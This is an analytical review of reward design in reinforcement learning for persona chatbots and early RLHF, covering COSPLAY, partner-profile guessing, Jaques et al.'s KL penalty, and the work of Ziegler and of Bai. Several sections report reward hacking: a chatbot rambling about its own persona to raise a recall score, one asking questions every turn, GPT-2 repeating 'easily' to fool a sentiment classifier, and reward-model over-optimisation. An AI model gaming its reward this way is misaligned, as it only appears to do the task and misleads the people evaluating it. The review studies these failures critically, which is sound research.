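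F1 is also an odd basis for choosing the weights, because it doesn't take the persona into account. The "hunting" chatbot scored 16.34, well above the fluent but bland one at 12.77. Both scored too low to be chosen, but a search over more weightings could have found one that increased word overlap without improving conversation, much as the string of common words did at ConvAI2. The weights were also compared on dialogues already used in the supervised phase, which may partly explain why the chosen weights scored 20.75 on those dialogues and only 17.78 on new ones.

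Mesgar and colleagues suggest that optimizing the weights more precisely might improve the results. Later researchers have looked for ways to avoid fixing the weights in advance. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) shifts the weights during training towards whichever objective has the most room for improvement, and its models reach better trade-offs than the baselines. *SAW* (2026) resets the weights for each batch according to how much each reward varies. If all sampled replies score the same on a reward, the model can't learn anything from it, so giving it less weight does little harm.

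Increasing the weight on one part of a reward doesn't reliably improve that part, even in much larger models. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained with a three-part reward to write formal descriptions of workflows. Giving one part three times the weight of the others did not improve that part for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and seemed to destabilize training. Changing the weights did affect a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but not always in the intended direction.

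### Results with the classifier and with people

On PersonaChat's validation dialogues, the fully trained system differed only modestly from its supervised starting point:

| | Supervised | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Entailing pairs | 11.14% | 14.81% |
| Neutral pairs | 87.04% | 83.43% |
| Contradicting pairs | 1.82% | 1.75% |
| F1 | 17.06 | 17.78 |
| Perplexity | 21.31 | 22.64 |

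The same classifier supplied the reward and produced these percentages, an overlap that Song and colleagues had avoided in their evaluation. The human judgements therefore matter more here.

Seven judges rated replies from both systems on 100 samples, with the persona and the preceding conversation in view. They labelled a reply consistent if it related to a persona fact and contradicted neither the persona nor the conversation. The share of consistent replies rose from 43.71% to 52.71%, and the share of contradictory ones fell from 17.71% to 14.00%. The judges also rated fluency, which included low repetitiveness, on a scale from 1 to 5. It rose from 3.33 to 3.50, so the balanced reward evidently avoided the repetition of the "hunting" chatbot.

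The percentages match 700 labels per system, which means that all seven judges labelled every reply. Contradiction labels fell from 124 to 98. But seven people reading the same reply mostly react to the same words, so these labels carry much less information than labels on 700 separate replies would. If the judges had always agreed, the experiment would amount to 100 observations per system. A fall from 18 contradictions to 14 could then easily be due to chance, and a rise in consistent replies from 44 to 53 might be too. The true uncertainty lies between that of 100 and 700 independent observations. The gain in consistency is more convincing than the fall in contradictions.

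Mesgar and colleagues also report how the labels changed from one system to the other. Where the supervised reply was contradictory, the new reply was consistent 52.48% of the time and still contradictory 25.47% of the time. Where the supervised reply was consistent, the new one was contradictory 14.82% of the time. About 92 contradiction labels disappeared and about 67 new ones appeared, so the training made some replies worse while improving others. Some turnover is inevitable because the systems wrote different replies to the same messages.

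Mesgar and colleagues suggest two causes for the new contradictions. The classifier may have misclassified a contradiction as entailment, or high scores for topic and fluency may have outweighed the penalty. The second explanation is plausible because, with the weights used, the penalty for contradicting one fact of five is only 0.16.

### Contradictions that the reward does not count

The judges found contradictions in 17.71% of the supervised system's replies, while the classifier's figure is 1.82%. Part of this tenfold gap comes from a difference in counting. Mesgar and colleagues describe the 1.82% as a share of responses, but their formula counts reply-fact pairs. If every contradictory reply contradicted exactly one of five facts, 1.82% of pairs would mean 9.1% of replies. If some contradicted several facts, the share would be lower.

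That leaves at least half of the judges' figure unexplained. The samples differ, and with only 100 replies the human percentage could be off by several points. The judges also looked for contradictions of the earlier conversation, which is not part of the classifier's input. Finally, the classifier may fail to detect contradictions in machine-written text.

By the same conversion, the 11.14% of pairs that the classifier labels as entailment would be at most 55.7% of replies, which is more than the 43.71% that the judges called consistent. This suggests that the classifier may find entailment more often than people do and contradiction less often, rather than simply defaulting to neutral. That is a problem for a training signal, because it would readily reward replies for mentioning the persona and seldom penalize them for getting it wrong.

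The penalty for contradictions contributed little to the rise in $R_1$ on the validation dialogues. If each label counts as a full score of 1, $R_1$ averages 0.1114 − 2 × 0.0182 = 0.075 for the supervised system and 0.1481 − 2 × 0.0175 = 0.113 for the trained one. About 96% of that rise comes from additional entailments and only 4% from fewer contradictions. The training mainly taught the chatbot to talk about its persona more often, which may have reduced contradictions as a side effect if true statements replaced false ones.

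Doubling the penalty does not solve this, because the penalty applies only to contradictions the classifier detects. A better classifier might, and Mesgar and colleagues suggest one, but it would need to check replies against more than the persona. Nie and colleagues give an example in which a chatbot calls itself a stay-at-home mom and, when asked about its children, answers, "I don't have any kids yet". Unless the persona mentions children, $R_1$ has no fact to compare with this answer. The detector built by Nie and colleagues pairs the latest reply with each earlier utterance by the same speaker and keeps the highest contradiction score. A reward built this way could penalize the second statement, but it would still miss contradictions that are only apparent from what the partner said in between.

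## Rewarding attention to the partner: generated partner profiles and COSPLAY

The consistency rewards of Song and colleagues and of Mesgar and colleagues compare a reply with the chatbot's own persona, so a chatbot can score well without learning anything about its partner. P² Bot's reward gave some credit for what the partner revealed. Two later systems focus more on the partner. One predicts the partner's profile before replying, and the other, COSPLAY, is rewarded when a conversation covers both speakers' personas.

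### Guessing who the partner is

A chatbot that meets a new user rarely has a profile of that user. *Partner Personas Generation for Diverse Dialogue Generation* (Lu, Lam and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains one language model to predict the profile and another to write the reply. The first model takes the chatbot's own persona and the conversation so far, and generates a complete profile of the partner in the usual first-person sentences. The second model takes the same input plus the predicted profile, and generates the reply. Both models start with supervised training on PersonaChat, during which the second model receives the partner's true profile.

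Reinforcement learning then trains the two together. The reward comes from a classifier that Lu and colleagues call a critic, whereas the critic of Mesgar and colleagues only predicted the reward. To train the classifier, Lu and colleagues paired a speaker's persona with a reply by the same speaker and labelled the pair a match. They then swapped the replies of two such pairs to create two mismatches. They trained the classifier on about 130,000 pairs, half of them mismatches.

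During reinforcement learning the critic stays fixed. It reads the guessed profile and the generated reply, and the reward $R$ is +1 if it judges them a match and −1 if it doesn't. The updates are

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{guesser}} = \alpha R\,\nabla \log p(g \mid s, c)$$

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{replier}} = \alpha R\,\nabla \log p(y \mid s, g, c)$$

where $g$ is the guessed profile, $y$ the reply, $s$ the chatbot's own persona, $c$ the conversation and $\alpha$ the step size. This is REINFORCE without a baseline, and both models get the same reward. Lu and colleagues wanted to reward good replies that differ from the recorded human one, which supervised training can't do. They also wanted the guesser to learn which facts are useful for the next reply, and the replier to get used to profiles that contain mistakes.

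### Agreement is not accuracy

The critic checks whether two generated texts fit each other. Its input doesn't include the partner's true profile or the conversation, so a wrong guess can receive the full reward. In one example from the paper, the partner is a carpenter who likes poker, and the guesser describes a financial analyst at a brewery who goes to the casino at weekends. The table shows the rewards for some invented replies, assuming the critic makes no mistakes.

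| Guessed job | Reply | Guess correct? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | "i work in finance too" | No | +1 |
| Financial analyst | "i build furniture as well" | No | −1 |
| Carpenter | "i build furniture as well" | Yes | +1 |
| Carpenter | "i love jazz" | Yes | −1 |

The reply about furniture suits the real partner, but it earns −1 when the guess is wrong. A correct guess also earns −1 if the reply does not reflect it. In principle, the two models could converge on one stock profile and one stock reply and earn +1 every time, regardless of the partner.

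Another problem is that the critic was trained to match replies with the speaker's own persona rather than the partner's. *Partner Personas Generation for Dialogue Response Generation* (Lu, Lam and colleagues, 2022), the conference version of the paper, explains in a footnote that this made the critic more accurate. It got about 75% of test pairs right, compared with about 60% when trained on the partner's persona and 50% for random guessing. People seldom talk about their partner, so a reply contains few clues to who the partner is.

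However, the more accurate critic was trained on examples in which the persona and the reply belong to the same person. During reinforcement learning, it scores the chatbot's reply against a profile of the partner. It should therefore give high scores most readily when the chatbot talks as if it were the partner.

The printed samples fit this suspicion. The two versions of the paper show seven of the system's replies, and in six the chatbot claims something about itself that the guesser attributed to the partner. When the guessed profile includes "I am an army ranger", the chatbot replies, "I am a general in the army." To a partner who grows food in a garden, it replies, "I have a small garden in my home." Lu and colleagues present these replies as successes because the chatbot takes up the partner's identity.

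Some of the claims may be true of the chatbot's own persona, which the papers mostly don't show. People also like to mention shared interests when they meet. The critic may not be the cause either, because the replier reads two sets of first-person sentences side by side and could confuse them even without reinforcement learning. Samples from before that training would help settle this. A score for consistency with the chatbot's own persona would help too, but neither version reports one.

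### What the critic improved

The 2021 version used GPT-2, a pretrained language model, for both the guesser and the replier. Like F1, the METEOR score in the table compares a reply with the recorded human reply, but it also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches.

| Version | Perplexity | METEOR | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No partner profile | 17.86 | 24.62 | 0.1502 |
| Guessed profile, supervised only | 17.39 | 24.81 | 0.1543 |
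| + reward for the guesser | 17.01 | 25.55 | 0.1602 |
| + reward for the replier | 16.87 | 25.88 | 0.1664 |
| + reward for both | 17.16 | 26.36 | 0.1726 |

The guessed profile added little until reinforcement learning began. The reward then raised METEOR from 24.81 to 26.36 and distinct-2 from 0.1543 to 0.1726, so this system did not become less varied, unlike RCDG when trained on its consistency reward alone. Rewarding only the replier, with the guesser unchanged, produced about two thirds of the METEOR gain. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training the replier on imperfect profiles. Supervised training on guessed profiles could also do this, but Lu and colleagues don't include that comparison.

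The conference version started from DialoGPT, a model pretrained on online conversations. In that version, the reward raised BLEU from 0.8068 to 1.0862 and lowered perplexity from 13.91 to 13.05. With reworded personas, BLEU rose less, from 0.6583 to 0.7380, and perplexity barely improved.

Lu and colleagues stress that their system beat a chatbot given the partner's true profile, which scored 0.8105 on BLEU, but only their system was trained with reinforcement learning. Before that training, it scored 0.8068 with guessed profiles, almost the same as the chatbot with true ones. On this evidence, whether the profile is true has little effect on BLEU scores, so they can't show whether the guesses are any good.

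The human evaluation also didn't test whether the guessed profiles were correct. Annotators preferred the system's replies to those of the chatbot with true profiles in 58% to 60% of comparisons, depending on the question. The 2021 version reported 69% to 80%, based on 70 cases instead of 200. Annotators also preferred the guessed profiles to the true ones, finding them more coherent 59% of the time and more interesting 61% of the time.

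The best evidence that the guesses still reflected the partner's true profile is that the guesser gave that profile a higher probability (lower perplexity) as training went on, even though the reward didn't depend on it. The guesser had started with supervised training on true profiles. Reinforcement learning then used a learning rate a hundred times lower and ended when the validation loss stopped improving. These limits may have kept the two models from learning to earn reward through guesses unrelated to the true profile. Multiplying the reward for either model by 10 made the results slightly worse, and raising it further damaged the replies.

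### The charge of egocentrism

Xu and colleagues argue that research on persona consistency has made chatbots increasingly egocentric, meaning that their replies keep returning to their own persona and ignore what the partner has said. They built COSPLAY to correct this. In their example, the chatbot's persona loves to sing. When asked "what is your family like?", an earlier system answers, "They are okey, but I like to sing in the park". When the partner mentions liking music and playing the guitar, earlier systems reply "I love to sing songs" or "I have a friend", where a person might have asked whether the partner plays in a band.

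Xu and colleagues support the diagnosis with examples but do not count how often such replies occur. Persona rewards also can't be the only cause, because they compare against two systems, P² Bot and TransferTransfo, and TransferTransfo had only supervised training.

*Will I Sound Like Me?* provides an independent example, again without reinforcement learning. Its method makes a chatbot choose words that would identify its persona to a listener. In one exchange, the persona has worked at the same company for 15 years, and the partner says, "I am an alcoholic who is recovering." The original TransferTransfo chatbot says it is sorry to hear that, then falsely claims to be a retired athlete. With the new method, it answers "i work in a company and i'm a workaholic," which matches the persona's job but no longer expresses sympathy.

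There were signs of the problem at ConvAI2 too. After each conversation, judges tried to distinguish the chatbot's persona from a random one. They succeeded 98% of the time for the TransferTransfo team's entry and 90% for Lost in Conversation, but rated the TransferTransfo entry less engaging (2.68 out of 4, against 3.11). Dinan and colleagues often saw chatbots repeat persona sentences almost word for word, and suggest that this makes a persona easy to recognize but the conversation dull. The TransferTransfo entry also asked far too many questions, so its lower rating can't be attributed to copying alone.

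### Scoring how much of both personas comes up

COSPLAY treats the two speakers as a team. Its rewards are based on concept sets, the content words left after a program removes common words and reduces the others to their basic form. The 2,600 concepts in its vocabulary come from ConceptNet, a large graph that links everyday words by meaning. The distance between two concepts is the length of the shortest path between them in this graph.

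As in P² Bot, the learner talks to a frozen copy of itself for three turns each. The recall score is the share of persona concepts, from both speakers together, that the simulated conversation covers:

$$S_{\text{rec}} = \frac{\text{persona concepts covered by the conversation}}{\text{all concepts in the two personas}}$$

A persona concept counts as covered if the conversation contains a concept less than 0.2 away from it, so a closely related word is enough.

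Suppose the chatbot's persona gives the set {dog, sing} and the partner's gives {guitar, bank}. The partner opens with "what do you do for fun?" If only exact matches count, some possible exchanges score as follows.

| Chatbot | Partner | Covered | $S_{\text{rec}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "i love to sing" | "cool" | sing | 0.25 |
| "what about you?" | "i play the guitar" | guitar | 0.25 |
| "i love to sing, and you?" | "i play the guitar" | sing, guitar | 0.50 |
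| "i sing and i have dogs" | "i play guitar and i work in a bank" | all four | 1.00 |

The score counts each concept once, so repeating a fact doesn't raise it. This closes a loophole in P² Bot's reward. But the last exchange gets the highest possible score even though the two speakers only list facts about themselves, because the formula doesn't consider who mentions a concept or why.

Matching single words causes errors of its own. One persona in the paper includes bird watching, but COSPLAY produces "I'm watching TV", which uses only half of the phrase. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest extending the method to phrases. A recall score based on single words would also count "watching" as a mention of the chatbot's hobby.

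### From rambling to asking

Xu and colleagues expected the recall score to make the chatbot curious, because the partner's concepts are more likely to come up if the partner gets a chance to talk. Instead, the chatbot stopped paying attention to the partner during training and rambled about its own persona. They write that "the model finds a bad way to get a big reward." This is a clear case of reward hacking, since a score meant to reduce egocentrism increased it. However, they print no samples or figures from the run.

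The arithmetic above suggests why. The chatbot can cover its own half of the concepts by stating them, but a question helps only if the partner answers with a persona fact that would not have come up anyway. The practice partner is also a persona chatbot, and Zemlyanskiy and Sha found that such chatbots reveal their facts in response to almost anything. If this one did too, the learner lost little reward by rambling instead of asking questions.

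The remedy was to add a coherence score:

$$S_{\text{coh}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\log P_{\text{reply}} + \log P_{\text{next}}\big)$$

A classifier estimates $P_{\text{reply}}$, the probability that the chatbot's reply really follows the conversation so far, and $P_{\text{next}}$, the probability that the partner's next utterance really follows that reply. Xu and colleagues average the recall and coherence scores to get their Mutual Benefit Reward.

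Take two exchanges from the table and give them invented probabilities. For "i love to sing, and you?", let the classifier's probabilities be 0.9 and 0.8, which makes the coherence score −0.16. For the exchange of lists, let them be 0.4 and 0.3, which makes it −1.06. Ignoring the rescaling that COSPLAY applies to each batch of rewards, the totals are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.50 - 0.16) = 0.17 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(1.00 - 1.06) = -0.03$$

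The exchange with the question now gets the higher reward, even though it covers half as many concepts. Questions do well on both scores because they bring out the partner's persona facts, and because the answer to a direct question is easy to recognize as the next utterance, which raises $P_{\text{next}}$. With the combined reward, the chatbot began to add questions to its replies, as Xu and colleagues had hoped.

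### A reward for common ground

COSPLAY's other main reward encourages topics that lie between the two personas:

$$R_{\text{com}} = \frac{1}{D(F, S) + D(F, P)}$$

$F$, $S$ and $P$ are the concept sets of the conversation, the chatbot's persona and the partner's persona, and $D$ is the average distance between the concepts in two sets. Xu and colleagues explain the formula with a triangle that has the two personas as fixed corners and the conversation as a movable one. The two sides that meet at the conversation can't add up to less than the side between the personas, so the reward is highest when the conversation lies on the line between the two personas.

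However, the ends of the line earn the same reward. Suppose that one speaker's only concept is "sing", the other's is "guitar", and the distance between them is 0.6. A conversation about bands, 0.3 from each, has a total distance of 0.6 and a reward of 1.67. A conversation about only singing is practically 0 from one persona and 0.6 from the other, so its reward is the same. In this simple case, the formula doesn't distinguish common ground from egocentric talk.

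With larger personas, the formula gives the highest reward to a conversation that mentions only the one concept closest to both personas, such as "music". This is because $D$ is an average over the concepts that come up, so adding any concept further away than the average lowers the reward. The recall score has the opposite effect because it rises with every additional persona concept. This may be why the two rewards work better together. A third reward protects fluency in the same way as P² Bot's language-style reward. All three have equal weight.

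See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, found a similar danger when they pushed a chatbot to use words related to the partner's last message. They adjusted word scores as the chatbot wrote, without further training. At a moderate setting, it answered "Do you go get coffee often" with "I do, usually at starbucks." At a high setting, it answered "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc." None of the settings they tried improved on the original chatbot in human ratings.

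Training before reinforcement learning also shapes COSPLAY's replies. The system learns to copy concepts into them from a list of 250 related to its own persona and the partner's last message. When its persona is a singer and the partner is a guitarist, the list includes "band", and the system asks, "Do you play in a band?" It answers the question about family with "My parents are very nice, but they do not like my singing." This is more logical than the earlier system's line about the park, but both bring the conversation back to singing.

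### Too many questions and when to stop

COSPLAY asked questions more and more often as training continued. To see where this would lead, Xu and colleagues trained it past the point where they would normally have stopped. It came to ask a question in nearly every reply, and its performance fell. Their solution was early stopping, which here meant ending training when F1, a measure that is not part of the reward, started to get worse.

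A measure outside the reward can catch damage that the reward misses, and F1 takes little compute. But stopping early doesn't change the reward. If training continued, the finished chatbot would end up asking a question every time, and F1 is used to choose when to stop before that happens.

F1 may not be a good measure of how many questions a chatbot should ask. See and colleagues report that people ask a question in 28.8% of PersonaChat utterances. A chatbot that asks one every time adds words that most of the recorded replies lack, which lowers its F1 even if users don't mind the questions.

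To find out what people prefer, See and colleagues built a chatbot whose question rate they could set. They grouped the training examples by how often they contained a question mark and gave the chatbot the group's number as an extra input. Crowdworkers then had six-turn conversations with versions at different settings. They found the chatbot most engaging when it asked a question in 65.7% of its utterances, more than twice the human rate, and thought it listened best at 48.9%. Even at 99.5%, only 11.9% of crowdworkers said it asked too many questions.

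If these preferences also hold for COSPLAY, using F1 to decide when to stop training could end it before the chatbot asks as many questions as people would enjoy. Xu and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no human ratings from different points in training. Setting the question rate directly avoids the problem, because designers can test several rates and keep the one people like best.

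This tolerance for questions may be specific to PersonaChat's getting-to-know-you task, and See and colleagues warn that constant questions may be less welcome in ordinary conversation. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 11 of 22 participants said that a chatbot called Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, largely because it kept asking questions. One felt "pushed" and wanted time to relax.

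### Results on a scale that favours the partner

The table compares COSPLAY with P² Bot. The two human ratings are out of 5.

| | P² Bot | COSPLAY |
|---|---|---|
| F1, original personas | 19.77 | 20.16 |
| F1, reworded personas | 19.08 | 18.79 |
| Hits@1, original personas | 81.9 | 85.5 |
| Perplexity, original personas | 15.12 | 16.77 |
| Engagingness | 3.98 | 4.35 |
| Consistency | 4.31 | 4.37 |

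COSPLAY leads on F1 with the original personas but trails with the reworded ones. Reinforcement learning raised its score from the supervised version's 19.25 to 19.28 with the fluency reward, 19.58 after adding the Mutual Benefit Reward and 20.16 after adding the common-ground reward. COSPLAY still scores below the ConvAI2 nonsense reply on this validation data. Xu and colleagues mention no separate dialogues for deciding when to stop training. If they also used the validation dialogues for this, they chose the stopping point by the score they reported, which would inflate it somewhat.

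Three crowdworkers rated each of 384 replies from each system. COSPLAY's lead in engagingness, 4.35 against 3.98, is much larger than its lead in consistency, and Xu and colleagues report both as statistically significant. However, both scales were defined partly in terms of COSPLAY's aims. A 5 for engagingness required a conversation built around common ground. For consistency, a reply that fitted the chatbot's own persona earned a 3, and only one that also took the partner's persona into account could earn a 5. The ratings therefore show that COSPLAY did more of what it was designed to do, but not that people would enjoy talking to it more.

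P² Bot's consistency rating is also hard to reconcile with the claim that it is egocentric. If the crowdworkers had used only the three defined grades, its average of 4.31 would mean that at least 65% of its replies got a 5 for considering the partner. The true share may be lower because they could also give a 2 or a 4. Still, P² Bot came within 0.06 of COSPLAY on a scale where ignoring the partner lowers the rating, which suggests that the egocentric replies in the paper's examples were not typical of P² Bot.

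## Penalising drift from human language: Jaques and colleagues, and early RLHF

COSPLAY, P² Bot and the system of Mesgar and colleagues all protected fluency by adding another score to the reward. The KL penalty instead discourages the chatbot from moving away from the model it was after supervised training. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used this penalty in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) when training chatbots without personas on their users' reactions. The penalty later became a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward fitted to people's judgements of its output.

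### Rewards from users' reactions

Jaques and colleagues trained more than 40 chatbots on film dialogue and Reddit conversations, put them on a website and recorded 14,232 pairs of user message and chatbot reply. Users could vote replies up or down but seldom did, so most of the reward came from what they wrote next. It combined seven scores with roughly equal weights:

- the sentiment of the user's message, computed by a model that predicts which of 64 emojis would suit it
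- a change from negative to positive sentiment during the conversation
- laughter, counted as the number of times the user typed "ha"
- the number of words in the user's answer
- the length of the conversation
- the similarity in meaning between the user's message and the chatbot's reply
- questions, with 0.5 for a question word and 0.5 for a question mark in the chatbot's reply

The question score depends only on the chatbot's own words, and Jaques and colleagues warned that a chatbot could easily exploit it.

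A year later, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, chose the scores more carefully. They computed 30 candidate scores on a larger set of about 45,000 pairs and kept eight that were higher for replies with upvotes than for replies with downvotes. Conversation length failed this test, so they dropped it. Two new scores penalized repetition.

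### Learning from recorded conversations

Both papers use offline reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot learns from a fixed set of recorded conversations without trying out new replies during training. Researchers can therefore test the chatbot before the public talks to it, and can apply new rewards to old conversations. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, adds that training a chatbot live would be tedious for users because its early replies would be mostly nonsense.

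REINFORCE needs fresh replies from the current chatbot, so Jaques and colleagues used Q-learning instead. A network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after choosing word $a$ in situation $s$. Training moves each estimate towards

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

which is the reward received now plus the discounted estimate for the best next word. The chatbot has 20,000 words to choose from, and the recordings contain almost none of them in any given situation. For the rest, the network has to guess, and the maximum picks out the guesses that are too high. Suppose that every word is really worth 0 and that the estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 20,000 estimates would then be about 0.4.

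In live training, the chatbot would say the overrated word, get a poor reward and lower its estimate for that word. Offline, nothing corrects the mistake, and the formula carries it into the estimates for earlier words. Jaques and colleagues tried to counter this by computing each estimate five times, with random parts of the network switched off, and using the lowest. On its own, this did little to improve the human ratings. The KL penalty was more effective because it kept the chatbot close to ordinary language, which the recordings cover better.

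### The penalty on two words

The chatbot with the penalty maximizes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]}{c} - \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t)}{p(y_t)}\Big]$$

where $\pi$ gives the trained chatbot's word probabilities and $p$ the original's, both conditional on the conversation and the words so far. The constant $c$, here 2, sets how much the reward counts. For a single reply, the penalty is the sum of the log ratios of its words.

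Suppose a user writes "i got a puppy" and the trained chatbot now tends to use question words. "How cute" and "why puppy" each contain one, so each gets 0.5 from the question score, or 0.25 after division by $c$. The probabilities in the table are invented, and the first word's probability is listed before the second's.

| Reply | Original | Trained | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
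| "how cute" | 0.05, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.69 + 0.41 = 1.10 | −0.85 |
| "why puppy" | 0.02, 0.001 | 0.50, 0.20 | 3.22 + 5.30 = 8.52 | −8.27 |

The two replies get the same reward but different penalties, because the original chatbot would hardly ever have written "puppy" after "why". A word that the trained chatbot uses less often than the original does has a negative log ratio, which gives a small bonus, but the average penalty over the trained chatbot's replies is never below zero.

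The penalty has two parts. One rewards words with a high $\log p$, much as the fluency scores of P² Bot and of Mesgar and colleagues did. On its own, this part is highest when the chatbot always gives the most probable reply. The other part, $-\log \pi$, rewards the chatbot for spreading its probability over many replies. Their sum is highest when the trained chatbot behaves exactly like the original.

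### What happened without it

Without the penalty, the chatbot's word probabilities quickly diverged from the original model's and kept diverging. The chatbot asked a question in every turn, and every reply reached the 30-word limit. When a user wrote, "yes, i want to talk to you!", its answer began "where did you say to me?... you want to talk to you about you".

Jaques and colleagues describe this as exploiting the reward. That explains the questions but not the long replies, since none of the seven scores rewards length. The length and the broken grammar may come more from the inflated estimates of offline learning, so this is a mixed case of reward hacking and estimation error.

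With the penalty, the language stayed plausible and became more cheerful and polite. One reply to "hey, what's up?" was "i'm so happy that you're not alone", which is an odd answer but still English.

Crowdworkers chatted with each version and rated its quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7. The table shows the sum of the five averages, which can range from 5 to 35. Each column is for a different starting chatbot.

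| Chatbot | 2019 ratings | 2020 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no reinforcement learning | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| Rewards, no penalty | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| Rewards with penalty | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| Rewards with penalty, softened maximum | 14.67 | 11.30 |

The method in the last row replaces the maximum in Q-learning with a smoother function that overestimates less. Each figure has a margin of error of 1 to 2 points. In both papers, the chatbots with the penalty did significantly better as a group than those without it.

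The trained chatbots also got lower ratings from people than the original chatbot, which had not been trained on rewards. The penalty had only limited the damage from training. The 2019 paper leaves the original out of its table and reports only in a footnote that training did not improve quality ratings. The appendix to the 2020 paper reprints the ratings with the original included, and the gap is almost 4 points.

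The rewards did affect users' behaviour as intended. In the 2020 test, the chatbot in the last row drew more positive reactions than the original, according to the reward's own scores for users' responses, though its ratings were much lower. Jaques and colleagues conclude that their rewards probably don't cover everything that makes a conversation good. They also found that the trained chatbots repeated themselves more, despite the scores meant to discourage it, and suspect that the small dataset had limited them to a few topics that had once gone well.

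Tests with one reward at a time support the same conclusion. With the penalty in place, a chatbot trained only to ask questions scored 4.31 for fluency in the 2019 ratings, almost the same as the original's 4.34. The most exploitable reward therefore did not visibly harm the grammar. But no single reward in either paper produced a total above the original's. The closest was the 2020 reward for avoiding repetition, with a total of 15.48 compared with the original's 16.03, a difference well within the margin of error.

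Jaques and colleagues also tried a simpler safeguard, which failed. It drew candidate words from the original chatbot and chose the one with the highest $Q$ estimate. In 2019 this version scored 10.58, below the one with no safeguard, and its fluency was only 1.87. They attribute this to drift in the network making the estimates, which had made its estimates for natural language unrealistic.

### The penalty in early RLHF

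Two months after the first of these papers, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to GPT-2, a much larger language model from OpenAI. People chose the best of four continuations of a passage or the best of four summaries. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the language model then trained on

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

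where $x$ is the passage, $y$ the new text and $\rho$ the original model. This is the same objective as before, with the weight now on the penalty instead of the reward. Unlike Jaques and colleagues, they sampled new text throughout this training.

Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty. It encourages varied output. It keeps the text within the range where the reward model is reliable, much as it had kept the earlier chatbots close to their recordings. And in tasks where people judged only style, such as how happy a continuation sounded, it kept the text coherent and on topic.

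They also show what happens without the penalty. A classifier trained on Amazon reviews supplied the reward, and the model had to continue passages from novels in a positive tone. All six printed samples are identical, even though the passages differ, and include the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier's average score for such text corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive. This is a clearer case of reward hacking than the chatbot that asked "where did you say to me?", because the model was rewarded for text it had produced itself, so the failure can't come from misjudging recorded data.

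Replacing the penalty with only a bonus for variety also produced gibberish, though it was less uniform. The chatbot that Mesgar and colleagues rewarded only for fluency had instead become bland. Together, these results suggest that both parts of the KL penalty are necessary.

Ziegler and colleagues also give the policy that the penalized objective favours in the end:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

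Two texts with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other. In the puppy example, the original chatbot was 500 times as likely to write "how cute" as "why puppy", and under this formula that ratio would stay the same however large the reward for question words.

A difference in reward can still override the original odds if $\beta$ is small. For news summaries, Ziegler and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 and scaled the rewards to a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's output. At that setting, one extra standard deviation of reward multiplies a summary's odds by about 22,000. For the happy continuations, they instead adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the KL near 10. A KL of 10 over 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) makes each token about 1.5 times as likely as before, on average. By comparison, "Why puppy" reached 8.5 in two words.

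The penalty keeps the language natural, whatever text is rewarded. A programming error once reversed the reward but, in effect, still held the model to natural text. The researchers had told raters to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model learned to write only those, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

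### A penalty that hardly counts

By 2022 at least one prominent system used a much weaker penalty. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained chatbots of up to 52 billion parameters on people's choices between two replies. The researchers multiplied the KL by only 0.001 and wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The KL usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually took less than 0.1 off the reward. On their scale, a difference of 0.1 between two replies means that people should prefer the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time.

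Part of the reason may be that people were choosing between complete, helpful replies. A reward model fitted to those choices should be more likely to give gibberish a low score than a sentiment classifier, which can score it highly. Bai and colleagues also used a learning rate one hundredth of that in pretraining, and PPO, an algorithm that limits the size of each update.

They still used the KL to measure how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point. For much of the training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the KL. They explain that, near the starting point, a small change in the model changes the reward in proportion to its size, but the KL in proportion to the square of its size.

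The reward became less trustworthy when the chatbot was far from its starting point. Bai and colleagues fitted two reward models to separate halves of the human choices, trained the chatbot on one and checked it with the other. Their scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign of over-optimisation.

### Who cites whom

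Published sources trace the penalty used in RLHF to earlier dialogue research. Ziegler and colleagues introduce it with the words "Following Jaques et al. (2017; 2019)". The 2019 paper is the one on users' reactions. The other is *Sequence Tutor* (2016), published at a conference in 2017, which has the same formula. Ziegler and colleagues list it as an example of rewards based on music theory. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, also describes the penalty as being used in dialogue agents before it was adopted for large pretrained models.

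Bai and colleagues cite none of the Jaques papers. They credit the penalty to Stiennon and colleagues, whose summarization paper shares six authors with Ziegler and colleagues' paper. The connection to Jaques is therefore indirect.

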